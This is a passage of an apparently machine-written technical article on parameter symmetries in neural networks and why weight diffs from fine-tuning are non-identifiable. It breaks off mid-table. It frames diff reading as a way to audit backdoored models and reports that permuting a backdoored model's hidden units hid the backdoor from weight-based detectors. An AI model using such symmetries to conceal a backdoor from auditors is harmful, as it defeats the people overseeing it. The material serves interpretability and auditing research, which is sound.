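# Parameter-space symmetries and the non-identifiability of weight diffs

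## Weight diffs and what it means for two networks to be the same

A weight diff is the result of subtracting a base model's weights, entry by entry, from the weights of a model fine-tuned from it. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts to improve a neural network's outputs. They are arranged in matrices, and the network computes its output by multiplying vectors by those matrices, with simple nonlinear steps in between. Fine-tuning starts from the trained weights of a general model and trains them further on a smaller, more specialized dataset. For a single matrix, the diff is ΔW = W_ft − W_base. For all the weights, collected into one list θ, it is Δθ = θ_ft − θ_base. Full fine-tuning can change every entry, so the diff has as many entries as the model has weights. For GPT-3, the language model used as an example in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021), that is 175 billion entries.

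Many different weight settings compute exactly the same function. Each entry of a diff therefore depends partly on what the fine-tune changed and partly on the two networks' coordinates, meaning the order, scale and axes in which their weights are written. Anyone who infers a mechanism from a diff has to know which part of the diff comes from the fine-tune and which from the coordinates.

### Why people read diffs

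Researchers study weight diffs mostly because they cannot read the training data. Developers who release a model's weights often keep its data private, and Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, add that even a public dataset may be too large to work with directly. There are also many fine-tuned models to study. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B alone on Hugging Face in July 2025. A good deal of bad behaviour also starts in fine-tuning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting the grader) and sycophancy as examples.

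The hardest case is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, study an auditor who has the weights of both models but knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour and has never seen the poisoned data. Prompting the model will probably not reveal the backdoor. Studying its activations, the intermediate vectors it computes on a given input, has a similar problem, because these methods detect only what occurs in the auditor's inputs, and a trigger that only its author knows will usually occur in none of them. Zhong and Raghunathan cite a benchmark in which one popular activation method, the sparse autoencoder, had an F1 score of 0.702 at detecting a concept when half the samples contained it and 0.239 when 1% did. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of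 1.

A diff has no such gap, because base plus diff equals the fine-tuned model. The diff therefore contains everything the fine-tune did to the weights, including the trigger, though people may not be able to read it. Goel and colleagues turn reading the diff into a task in which a method receives a model, its fine-tuned version and a plain-language question about how they differ, and must answer the question. The task is attractive because researchers can plant a known change and check the answer against it.

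### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of these diffs come from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector of d numbers and passes it through a stack of blocks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe that running vector as the residual stream: each block reads from it and adds its own result. Writing h for the stream, one block computes

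h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier blocks.

The attention part moves information between positions. It has several parallel heads, each with four matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. The first three each map the stream's d numbers at a position to a smaller set of d_head numbers. To update position t, a head computes a query W_Q h_t and a key W_K h_s for each position s it may attend to. Their dot product, divided by √d_head, is a score, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the value vectors W_V h_s with those weights, and W_O maps the average back to d numbers in the stream. In this plain form, the four matrices affect the result only through two products, W_QK = W_Q^T W_K, which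 determines where the head attends, and W_OV = W_O W_V, which determines what it moves.

The MLP block computes W_2 σ(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2 at each position separately. W_1 widens the vector, σ applies the same nonlinear function to each coordinate, and W_2 narrows the vector again. Each coordinate of the wide vector is a hidden unit. Because σ acts on each coordinate separately, the hidden units form what Barez and colleagues call a privileged basis, a set of axes that the computation singles out. The residual stream has no such axes in the simplified transformer of Elhage and colleagues, who point out that rotating it, along with all the matrices that read from or write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

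Before each of these steps, the model also normalises the stream, adjusting the vector to a standard size. For any fixed input, this amounts to a linear map, a shift and one overall scale factor. Most of this can be folded into the neighbouring matrices, but the scale factor cannot, because it varies with the input. Real models differ from this basic design in other ways (Llama 3, for example, has a gated MLP and shares keys and values within groups of heads), and some of these differences affect the symmetries.

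Each matrix either reads from the stream or writes to it. The readers are W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_1, which take the stream as input, and the unembedding, which turns the last vector into word predictions. The writers are W_O and W_2, which add their output to the stream, and the embedding, which produces the first vector.

A common way to fine-tune a network with few trainable parameters is LoRA, introduced by Hu and colleagues. It freezes a weight matrix W_0 and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so that y = W_0x + BAx. The rank r can be as low as one or two. The weight diff is then ΔW = BA, though many pairs B and A give the same product.

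### Symmetry, orbit, invariant

The smallest two-layer network is y = w₂w₁x, where every variable is a single number. It computes 6x when w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, and also when w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 1.5. Multiplying w₁ by any non-zero c and dividing w₂ by c leaves the function unchanged.

That rescaling is a parameter symmetry. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give the general definition. Write f(θ, x) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x, and g·θ for the weights after some change g. The change is a symmetry if

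f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every θ and every x.

Symmetries form a group, because each one has an inverse and applying two in a row gives another symmetry. Transformers have many symmetries, including reordering hidden units and changing basis inside an attention head.

That definition requires the outputs to match for every x. Zhao and colleagues also describe looser symmetries, which preserve the output only on a particular batch of data, or only the average loss. These are too weak for finding backdoors, because a backdoored model may agree with a clean one on every prompt in a large test set and differ only on the one that triggers the backdoor. Two weight settings therefore count as functionally equivalent only if they agree on all inputs (or on some stated set of them).

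The orbit of a network is the set of all weight settings that its symmetries can reach. For the toy network at (2, 3), the orbit is every pair of numbers whose product is 6. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats each orbit as a single point in what it calls the quotient space. On this view, the weights in a file are one of many equally good ways to specify that point.

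A quantity is invariant if it has the same value all along an orbit, and covariant if it changes with the coordinates by a known rule. For example, when a road sign switches from miles to kilometres, a distance of 5 becomes about 8. The number is covariant because it changes by a fixed factor, while the ratio between two distances is invariant because it is the same in either unit. In the toy network, the product w₂w₁ is invariant, while w₁ alone is covariant, since rescaling multiplies it by c. Covariant quantities are fine to report as long as the coordinates are specified. "The first weight is 2" is a valid description of one file, but not of the function 6x, because the network can compute that function with any nonzero w₁.

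### Singular value decomposition

Several ways of reading a diff begin by splitting a matrix into simpler pieces with the singular value decomposition, or SVD. For example, the matrix M with top row (6, 8) and bottom row (4, −3) sends the vector (0.6, 0.8) to (10, 0) and the vector (0.8, −0.6) to (0, 5). The two input vectors have length one and are at right angles, and the two outputs are also at right angles. So M amounts to two separate operations, though its four entries show no obvious pattern. It multiplies the part of the input along (0.6, 0.8) by 10 and sends it out along (1, 0), and it multiplies the part along (0.8, −0.6) by 5 and sends it out along (0, 1).

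Every matrix comes apart like this. In the geometric picture of Austin (2009), in *We Recommend a Singular Value Decomposition*, one can always find a grid of perpendicular lines that the matrix carries onto another perpendicular grid. In symbols,

M = σ₁u₁v₁^T + σ₂u₂v₂^T,

where the v's are input directions, the u's are output directions, and the strengths σ, largest first, are the singular values (here 10 and 5). A bigger matrix has more terms, and the number of non-zero singular values is its rank.

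Dropping the weaker term from the example leaves the matrix with rows (6, 8) and (0, 0). No other rank-one matrix is closer to M, measured by the sum of squared errors over the entries. *Six and a half intuitions for SVD*, a tutorial for interpretability researchers, uses this property to explain what it means for the leading terms to be the most important part of a matrix. People apply SVD to diffs for the same reason. Zhong and Raghunathan, for instance, treat the leading output directions of ΔW as signs of newly learned behaviour.

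Which direction counts as "most important" depends on the coordinates, though. Swapping M's two output coordinates leaves the singular values at 10 and 5 and swaps the coordinates of the output directions. Any rotation of the output coordinates also preserves the singular values and rotates the output directions with it. But doubling the second output coordinate changes the bottom row to (8, −6) and makes both singular values 10, so the matrix no longer has a leading direction. If the next layer halves that coordinate before using it, the network still computes the same function. Rotation and reordering therefore preserve a ranking by singular value, but stretching can change it, so anyone who relies on such a ranking needs to know which of these transformations the architecture allows.

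### The question for diffs

Identifiability is the question of when a network's function determines its weights (and its architecture, in the formulation of *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026)). Because of symmetry, the function almost never determines the weights exactly. The more useful question is whether it determines them up to a known list of symmetries, so that any two weight settings with the same function lie in the same orbit. This holds in the toy network for the function 6x, since rescaling can turn any weight setting that computes it into any other. It doesn't hold for the function that is zero everywhere, since (0, 0), (0, 5) and (5, 0) all compute zero and no rescaling turns one into another. Zhao and colleagues report that real architectures also differ in this way. For feedforward networks with the smooth nonlinearity tanh, mathematicians have proved under certain conditions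 that any two weight settings with the same function are related by reordering and sign flips. Networks with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, can have weight settings that compute the same function but aren't related by any standard symmetry.

For a diff, which involves two networks, the question splits into two. The first is whether the change in function determines the diff. The second is whether a particular statement read off the diff would still be true after rewriting the networks in other coordinates. The toy network shows that these questions can have different answers. Suppose fine-tuning changes its function from 6x to 8x by raising w₂ from 3 to 4.

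| Version | Base (w₁, w₂) | Fine-tuned (w₁, w₂) | Diff | Function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As trained | (2, 3) | (2, 4) | (0, +1) | 6x → 8x |
| Both rescaled with c = 2 | (4, 1.5) | (4, 2) | (0, +0.5) | 6x → 8x |
| Only the fine-tuned one rescaled | (2, 3) | (4, 2) | (+2, −1) | 6x → 8x |

The three rows have the same change in function but different diffs, so the change in function does not determine the diff. Fixing the base model does not help much, because with the base at (2, 3), any pair with product 8 can be the fine-tuned model, and each gives a different diff. The diff by itself does not determine the change in function either. Adding (0, +1) to the second row's base, (4, 1.5), gives a model that computes 10x.

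Only some statements about this diff remain true when the networks are rewritten. "The second weight grew by 1" is true only in the top row. "Only the second weight changed, and it grew by a third" is true in the top two rows, where both networks use the same coordinates, but false in the last. "The product of the weights grew by a third" is true in every row. So some statements are safer than others, and much depends on whether the two networks are rewritten together or separately.

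*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses a principle of this kind from Barbiero and colleagues, though not in the context of diffs. If two internal descriptions are transformations of each other and lead to the same behaviour, any difference between their explanations comes from the interpreter's choice of representation, not from the model. The paper criticises the principle for leaving unclear how violating it causes an actual method to fail.

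An attacker has a reason to apply a symmetry like the one in the third row of the table, although nobody has an innocent reason to rescale an ordinary fine-tune, which starts from the base model's own weights. Permuting a model's hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes no output on any input, so a backdoor in the model works exactly as before. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that doing this to a backdoored model hid the backdoor from the weight-based methods they tested, but not from methods that compare activations or output probabilities.

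## Permuting and rescaling hidden units

Reordering the hidden units of an MLP block changes the entries of its weight matrices but none of its outputs. To see why, leave out the biases for a moment and write the block y = W_2 σ(W_1 x) as a sum over its n hidden units. Row j of W_1 holds the incoming weights of unit j, written w_j, and column j of W_2 holds its outgoing weights, a_j. Then

y = a_1 σ(w_1·x) + a_2 σ(w_2·x) + … + a_n σ(w_n·x).

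Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the network's output as long as each unit's incoming and outgoing weights move with it, because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter.

In matrix form, the same argument uses a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a vector by P puts its entries in a new order, and multiplying by P^T puts them back, so P^T P = I. Replace W_1 by P W_1, which reorders its rows, and W_2 by W_2 P^T, which reorders its columns to match. On any input x, the new block computes

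W_2 P^T σ(P W_1 x) = W_2 P^T P σ(W_1 x) = W_2 σ(W_1 x).

The first step works because σ applies the same function to every coordinate, so reordering before σ gives the same result as reordering after it. The second step uses P^T P = I. If the units have biases b_1, these become P b_1, and the output bias does not change.

Rescaling depends on the choice of σ. ReLU(z) is max(0, z), and for any positive c, max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z). Multiply one unit's incoming weights and bias by c, divide its outgoing weights by c, and its contribution becomes

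(a_j/c) ReLU(c w_j·x + c b_j) = (a_j/c) c ReLU(w_j·x + b_j) = a_j ReLU(w_j·x + b_j).

The bias must scale by the same factor as the incoming weights, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains, because otherwise the unit would switch on at a different input. Each unit can have its own factor, so a block with n ReLU units has n free scale factors.

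A ReLU network with two hidden units and no biases is enough to check both operations. If W_1 is the 2-by-2 identity matrix and W_2 = [2, 1], the network computes 2 ReLU(x_1) + ReLU(x_2), which equals 4 for the input (1, 2).

| Version | Rows of W_1 | W_2 | Hidden values | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | (1, 0), (0, 1) | [2, 1] | 1, 2 | 2·1 + 1·2 = 4 |
| Units swapped | (0, 1), (1, 0) | [1, 2] | 2, 1 | 1·2 + 2·1 = 4 |
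| Original, unit 2 scaled by 10 and 1/10 | (1, 0), (0, 10) | [2, 0.1] | 1, 20 | 2·1 + 0.1·20 = 4 |
| Swapped, then the new unit 2 scaled | (0, 1), (10, 0) | [1, 0.2] | 2, 10 | 1·2 + 0.2·10 = 4 |

All four versions compute the same function on every input, though subtracting any one of them from another leaves a difference that isn't zero.

In a network with several hidden layers, each layer's units can be reordered and rescaled separately, and the next layer's weights undo the change. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, give the general rule, which multiplies each weight matrix on the left by its own layer's reordering and scales and on the right by the inverse of the previous layer's. They also treat residual blocks, where a shortcut adds the block's input to its output. The units inside such a block can still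 be reordered and rescaled, but the coordinates of its output have to match those of the input. The hidden units of a transformer's MLP block are also internal, so reordering them requires no change elsewhere in the model.

### Which activations allow what

*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (Lim, Putterman et al., 2024) gives a rule that covers both cases. If invertible matrices A and B satisfy σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z, then (A W_1, W_2 B^{-1}) computes the same function as (W_1, W_2), because B^{-1} cancels B. For reordering, A and B are both P. For ReLU, they can also both be the same diagonal matrix, with any positive entries on the diagonal.

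Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), negating a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves its contribution unchanged. Rescaling does change the contribution, because tanh levels off at 1. In the two-unit network, the second unit would contribute tanh(2), about 0.96, before scaling and 0.1·tanh(20), about 0.1, after. The logistic sigmoid also allows sign flips, as Reed and Marks (1999) describe in *Neural Smithing*. Since sigmoid(z) = 1 − sigmoid(−z), the flip shifts the next layer's input by a constant, which that layer's bias can absorb.

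ReLU's rescaling symmetry also holds for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. It doesn't hold for a ReLU capped at 6. Deng and colleagues explain that an activation with two bends has a built-in scale, the distance between the bends.

GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use, multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. That probability changes with z, so scaling the input doesn't scale the output by the same factor. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026), a study of how optimisers treat rescaled copies of a transformer, therefore excludes the GELU block from the list of exact rescalings. The failure can be easy to miss for large inputs, where GELU is close to ReLU. In the two-unit network with GELU, multiplying the second unit's incoming weights by 10 and its outgoing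 weights by 1/10 moves the output on (1, 2) only from 3.637 to 3.683. But at x_2 = −1, the same unit contributes −0.159 before the scaling and almost exactly 0 after it. Of the symmetries on this list, a GELU block therefore has only the reorderings.

SwiGLU, the gated design, has three matrices instead of two:

y = W_2 [Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)],

where Swish(z) = z·sigmoid(z) and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The up path has no nonlinearity of its own, so multiplying a row of W_up by c and dividing the matching column of W_2 by c changes nothing. This works for negative c as well. The gate has no such freedom, because Swish, like GELU, doesn't scale. Reordering the units still works if row j of W_gate, row j of W_up and column j of W_2 all move together.

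Lim and colleagues also looked for an activation without symmetries. It can't act on each coordinate separately, since every such function allows reordering. Their FiGLU multiplies x, entry by entry, by sigmoid(Fx), where F is a random matrix that stays fixed during training. They prove that, with probability one, FiGLU allows neither reorderings nor diagonal scalings. They also prove that if an activation allows no pair A, B apart from the identity, a two-layer network with square invertible weight matrices has only one setting of the weights for each function it can compute.

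### Counting the copies

A typical network with n hidden units has n! copies that differ only in the order of those units. With tanh, each unit can also have either sign, which makes 2^n n! copies. The two-unit network has 2 orderings, and its tanh version has 8 copies. For ten tanh units, Reed and Marks calculate 3.7 billion copies. For 128 units, Deng and colleagues put the number of orderings, 128!, at about 3.86 × 10^215. With several hidden layers, the total is the product of the counts for each layer.

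Rescaling adds infinitely many copies, so it makes more sense to count dimensions. Each ReLU unit has one free scale, and fixing it removes one dimension. With biases, the two-unit network has nine parameters (four incoming weights, two hidden biases, two outgoing weights and an output bias), and fixing both scales leaves seven.

### Is the list complete?

Around 1990, Robert Hecht-Nielsen asked whether networks have symmetries beyond the known ones. In 1992, Héctor Sussmann showed that in a network with one hidden layer of tanh units, none of them redundant, any two weight settings that produce the same function differ only by swaps and sign flips of hidden units.

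Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, lists exactly when a unit is redundant:

- its outgoing weights are zero, so its incoming weights don't matter;
- its incoming weights are zero, so it only adds a constant;
- it has the same incoming weights and bias as another unit, so the two can share their outgoing weights in any proportion;
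- its incoming weights and bias are the negatives of another unit's, which comes to the same thing after a sign flip.

Each condition requires exact equalities, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet none of them, with probability one. Swaps and flips are therefore generically the only symmetries. Training isn't a random draw, however, and Farrugia-Roberts points out that it may favour redundant solutions because they are simpler. The set of weights equivalent to a redundant solution is much larger, and it is connected rather than made up of isolated copies. If half the units suffice for the function, a path of at most seven straight segments joins any two points in the set.

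The same paper gives a procedure for testing whether two of these networks are equivalent. For each network, the procedure merges or zeroes out redundant units, flips signs until the remaining incoming weights are positive (in the case of a single input), and sorts the units by incoming weight and then by bias. The two networks compute the same function exactly when they end up with identical weights.

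Researchers later extended Sussmann's theorem to more layers and other activations. They also studied which transformations of the whole weight space leave the network's function unchanged for every setting of the weights. In 1993, *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* showed that swaps and flips of tanh units form a group. According to Farrugia-Roberts, the paper also proved that these swaps and flips generate all the analytic symmetries of tanh networks of any depth. Analytic symmetries exclude transformations that are discontinuous or that act only on special weights.

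#### ReLU networks

With ReLU, the answers to these two questions come apart. For one hidden layer, things look much as they do for tanh. Deng and colleagues show that almost every function such a network computes has exactly n! representations once the scales are fixed. Exceptions do exist. With a single input x,

ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(1 − x) = ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(x − 1) + 2,

although no reordering or positive rescaling turns the left side into the right. It works because ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z). Flipping the two units leaves behind x + 1 and 1 − x, whose sum is the constant 2, and the output bias absorbs it. If one incoming weight were 1.01 instead of 1, the leftovers would no longer cancel.

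In deeper ReLU networks, extra symmetries can survive small changes to the weights. Consider a unit in the second hidden layer whose bias and incoming weights are all negative. Its inputs are ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so the unit never switches on. Small changes to its incoming weights, or any change to its outgoing weights, don't affect the network's output. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes this and three other mechanisms. Two units in neighbouring layers may never be active on the same input, which leaves the weight between them free. A later ReLU may erase a difference produced by earlier layers. The vectors reaching a layer may also all lie in a flat subspace, so tilting a unit's switching boundary around that subspace doesn't change the output.

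To estimate how common this is, Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random initialisations for each of several small architectures and measured the functional dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways that small weight changes can alter the function. It can be no larger than the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, because the freedom to rescale each unit removes one dimension. In networks with four layers of weights, 25% reached this limit at width 5, 48% at width 10 and 66% at width 15. With six layers, the shares were 1%, 3% and 5%. The method can only underestimate the dimension, so the true shares may be higher. The networks were tiny and untrained, and their input dimension grew along with their width. When the input stayed at five dimensions, widening the hidden layers made the shares slightly smaller.

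Not all ReLU networks have hidden symmetries, though. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove that every fully connected ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two has an open region of weights where the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling. (An open region contains a small ball around each of its points, so these weights are not isolated.) They also construct an open region where the function doesn't determine the weights this way, even though no unit can be removed. Pruning the redundant units of a deep ReLU network therefore doesn't guarantee that the remaining weights are unique up to reordering and rescaling, whereas in Sussmann's tanh networks extra freedom always means that a smaller network could compute the same function.

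Deng and colleagues study transformations of the whole weight space that preserve the network's function at every weight setting. They prove that if such a transformation is quasianalytic, meaning smooth and fully determined by its Taylor series at any one point, it is a fixed reordering of hidden units combined with positive rescalings, whose factors may vary with the weights. The theorem requires ReLU or leaky ReLU activations, at least two units in every hidden layer, and a set of inputs that contains an open ball. It is consistent with the hidden symmetries that Grigsby and colleagues found, because those exist at particular weights and no quasianalytic transformation of the whole space extends them.

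The main result of the same paper measures this redundancy using covering numbers. The covering number of an architecture is the smallest number of its functions such that every function it can compute lies within ε of one of them. For S parameters, H units with a free scale and G possible orderings, the upper bound is a constant times ε^{−(S−H)}/G. Ignoring symmetry would give ε^{−S}. The bound holds when the inputs are bounded and every weight lies between −B and B, for some B of at least 1. A matching lower bound shows that the exponent S − H can't be improved if the inputs include a small cube or ball and every hidden layer has at least two units. Deng and colleagues prove the division by G in the lower bound only in the limit of small ε, and only for one hidden layer or for architectures where almost every weight setting of full functional dimension is unique up to the two symmetries.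 It is an open question which deep architectures meet that last condition.

In a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, dividing by 128! is a large reduction, and rescaling contributes a further factor of 10^−256 at ε = 0.01. These reductions are modest relative to the size of a wide, deep network. At constant width W, the free scales account for only about one parameter in W + 1.

### What stays the same

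Reordering changes a unit's position, and rescaling changes how its scale is split between incoming and outgoing weights. Neither changes the function a_j ReLU(w_j·x + b_j) that the unit adds to the output, so the unordered collection of these functions is an invariant of the block. For example, all four versions in the first table have a unit that adds ReLU(x_2) to the output, but unit 2 has an incoming weight of 10 in only two of them.

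For ReLU, two things fix a unit's function. One is the outer product a_j w_j^T, the matrix that contains every product of an outgoing weight with an incoming weight. Rescaling leaves it alone, because (a_j/c)(c w_j)^T = a_j w_j^T. The other is the direction of w_j, meaning w_j divided by its length. (A bias fits in as one more incoming weight, on an input that always equals 1.) Their roles are clear from the fact that a ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero:

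y = the sum of (a_j w_j^T) x over the units with w_j·x > 0.

The outer product determines what a unit contributes when it is active, and the direction determines which inputs activate it. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) extends this description to deep networks by multiplying the weights along each path from input to output. Rescaling changes neither these path products nor the pattern of active units, which together determine the network's output for a given input.

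The outer product alone doesn't determine a unit's function, because flipping the signs of both its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the product unchanged. Suppose two units have the same non-zero outer product. Then their incoming weights are w and cw and their outgoing weights are a and a/c, for some non-zero number c. If c is positive, this is a rescaling and the two units compute the same function. If c is negative, the units are on for opposite halves of the input space. In the two-unit network, changing the second unit's incoming weights from (0, 1) to (0, −1) and its outgoing weight from 1 to −1 keeps its outer product at (0, 1). On the input (1, 2) that unit is now off, and the output falls from 4 to 2. Deep networks have the same problem. As *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) explains, rescaling by any non-zero factors preserves the path products, but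 it generally preserves the function only if the factors are positive. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) solves this by recording the sign of every weight along with the path products.

Other activation functions allow different changes to the weights, so they need different data. In the table, a and w are one unit's outgoing and incoming weights. For SwiGLU, g and u are the unit's rows of W_gate and W_up.

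| Activation | Freedom besides reordering | What fixes a unit's function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | (a, w) → (a/c, cw), c > 0 | a w^T and the direction of w |
| Tanh | (a, w) → (−a, −w) | a and w, up to a joint change of sign |
| GELU | none | a and w |
| SwiGLU | (a, u) → (a/c, cu), c ≠ 0 | g and a u^T |

With tanh, the outer product has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't determine the sign, which is harmless, or the scale, which affects what the unit computes. With SwiGLU, the outer product of the up and down weights determines the unit's function once the gate weights are known, because multiplying the up weights by any nonzero factor, even a negative one, and dividing the down weights by the same factor leaves the function unchanged.

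Reordering and rescaling hidden units doesn't change the collection of unit functions. Two networks with the same collection and the same output bias compute the same function, but networks with different collections can also compute the same function. For example, ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(1 − x) equals ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(x − 1) + 2, although the units differ. Splitting a unit into two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, also changes the collection without changing the function.

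## Changes of basis in attention heads and the residual stream

An attention head has no nonlinearity between its query and key matrices, or between its value and output matrices. Its internal coordinates can therefore be changed much more freely than those of an MLP's hidden units, which can only be reordered and, for some activations, rescaled.

### Inside one head

Written out, a head's score for position s when it updates position t is

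(W_Q h_t)^T (W_K h_s) / √d_head = h_t^T W_Q^T W_K h_s / √d_head,

so it depends on the two matrices only through W_QK = W_Q^T W_K. Take any invertible d_head-by-d_head matrix M. Replace W_Q by M W_Q and W_K by M^{-T} W_K, where M^{-T} is the inverse of M's transpose. The product becomes

(M W_Q)^T (M^{-T} W_K) = W_Q^T M^T M^{-T} W_K = W_Q^T W_K.

For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have dot product 5. If M has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), the query becomes (2, 3) and the key becomes (1, 1), and their dot product is still 5.

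The value–output pair works the same way. If p_s is the attention weight on position s, the head adds W_O Σ_s p_s W_V h_s to the residual stream. Because matrix multiplication is linear, this equals W_O W_V Σ_s p_s h_s. Replacing W_V by N W_V and W_O by W_O N^{-1}, for any invertible N, leaves the product W_OV = W_O W_V unchanged.

A statement such as "the fine-tune changed coordinate 5 of this head's queries" therefore describes the stored weights, not the head's function. Even the singular values of W_Q depend on the choice of M, since M can stretch some directions and shrink others. W_QK and W_OV don't depend on M or N, so they are invariants of the head.

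Each pair has d_head² free numbers, one for each entry of M or N. *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) calculates that this makes 1/(2H) of the attention weights redundant in a layer with H heads, each of size d/H. This is half the weights with one head and a sixteenth with eight.

The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order doesn't matter either, provided that each head's four matrices move together.

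Some models also have biases on the queries, keys and values. The query and key biases transform with their matrices, to M b_Q and M^{-T} b_K. Morrow shows that the key bias has no effect in plain attention. It adds the same amount to all of a given query's scores, and adding a constant to all of softmax's inputs doesn't change its output. Because the attention weights sum to one, the value bias only adds a constant to the head's output, which the output bias can absorb.

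### The symmetry theorem

Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved that for plain multi-head attention this list is generically complete (they leave out biases). Suppose two attention layers give the same output on every sequence of every length, and that

- every W_QK and W_OV has the full rank that the head size allows, which is d_head here;
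- within each layer, no two heads have the same W_QK.

Then some reordering of heads, together with an invertible M and N for each head, turns one layer's weights into the other's.

The proof starts by subtracting one layer from the other, which gives a layer that contains the heads of both, with the second layer's W_OV matrices negated, and always outputs zero. Tran and colleagues show that if all the W_QK in a layer are distinct and its total output is always zero, then every W_OV must be zero, so heads with different W_QK can't cancel each other. Full-rank matrices aren't zero, so each head must have a partner in the other layer with the same W_QK, and the partners' W_OV must also match. Finally, two full-rank factorisations of the same matrix always differ by an invertible matrix, which gives M and N.

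Both conditions matter. If two heads have the same W_QK, they attend to the same positions with the same weights, so only the sum of their W_OV matrices affects the output. The heads could then swap one row of W_V and the matching column of W_O without changing the output, and no choice of M and N would produce that swap. If a row of W_V is all zeros, the matching column of W_O can hold any numbers because it is always multiplied by zero. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy both conditions with probability one, though training could in principle produce exceptions.

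### Rotary position encoding

GPT-2 encodes word order by adding a position vector to each token vector before the first block. This changes the heads' inputs but not their internal structure. Most recent open models, including Llama, instead use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which acts between W_Q and W_K.

RoPE splits the d_head coordinates of each query and key into d_head/2 pairs and treats each pair as a plane. It turns each plane by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each plane. The dot product of a turned query and a turned key depends only on the offset n = s − t between their positions, and the score becomes

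h_t^T W_Q^T R_n W_K h_s / √d_head,

where R_n turns every plane by n steps. Inserting M as before gives W_Q^T M^T R_n M^{-T} W_K. The M's cancel only if M^T R_n = R_n M^T, and this has to hold at every offset.

Few matrices satisfy that. Because the planes turn at different speeds, M can't mix them. Within one plane, the only matrices that commute with rotations are scaled rotations, with rows (a, −b) and (b, a). So one can turn the query and the key by the same angle in any plane, and multiply the query's part in that plane by c if one divides the key's part by c.

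Stretching a single coordinate of the queries and shrinking the same coordinate of the keys doesn't preserve their dot products at every offset. For example, in a head with one plane, the query (1, 0) and the key (0, 1) have a dot product of 0 at offset zero. At an offset that rotates the key by a quarter turn, to (−1, 0), their dot product is −1. If we double the first coordinate of every query and halve the first coordinate of every key before rotation, the dot product is still 0 at offset zero, but it becomes −2 at the quarter turn.

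Each plane allows two free numbers, a and b, so the query–key freedom falls from d_head² numbers to d_head, or from 16,384 to 128 for the common head size of 128. RoPE doesn't act on the values, so the value–output freedom stays at 16,384. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui et al., 2026) proves that these symmetries, together with reordering the heads, are again generically the only ones. Its second condition now applies to the whole family of matrices W_Q^T R_n W_K. Every matrix in the family must be non-zero, and no two heads may have the same family.

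RoPE also changes which quantities describe a head completely. W_QK is still invariant under the smaller set of symmetries, but it only gives the scores at offset zero. Two heads can have the same W_QK and attend differently at every other distance. A full description needs two matrices for each plane i. One is W_Q^T P_i W_K, where P_i keeps plane i and sets the other coordinates to zero. The other is W_Q^T J_i W_K, where J_i also turns the plane by a quarter turn. Any rotation of a plane is a mixture of these two operations, so the d_head matrices together determine the score at every offset. (The key bias matters under RoPE too, because its contribution to a score now varies with the key's position.)

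### Shared keys and normalised queries

Many large models save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. If W_K becomes M^{-T} W_K, every query matrix in the group must become M W_Q with the same M. Heads that share a value matrix must also share its change of basis, as *Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) points out for rotations. We can therefore choose each change of basis only once per group, not once per head. Heads can still swap places within a group, and whole groups can swap places, but a head generally can't move to another group.

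Morrow's example is Llama-2-70B, which has 64 heads of size 128 in 8 groups. Morrow's count covers only grouping, and the table extends it to RoPE and the value–output side.

| One layer with 64 heads of size 128 | Query–key freedom | Value–output freedom |
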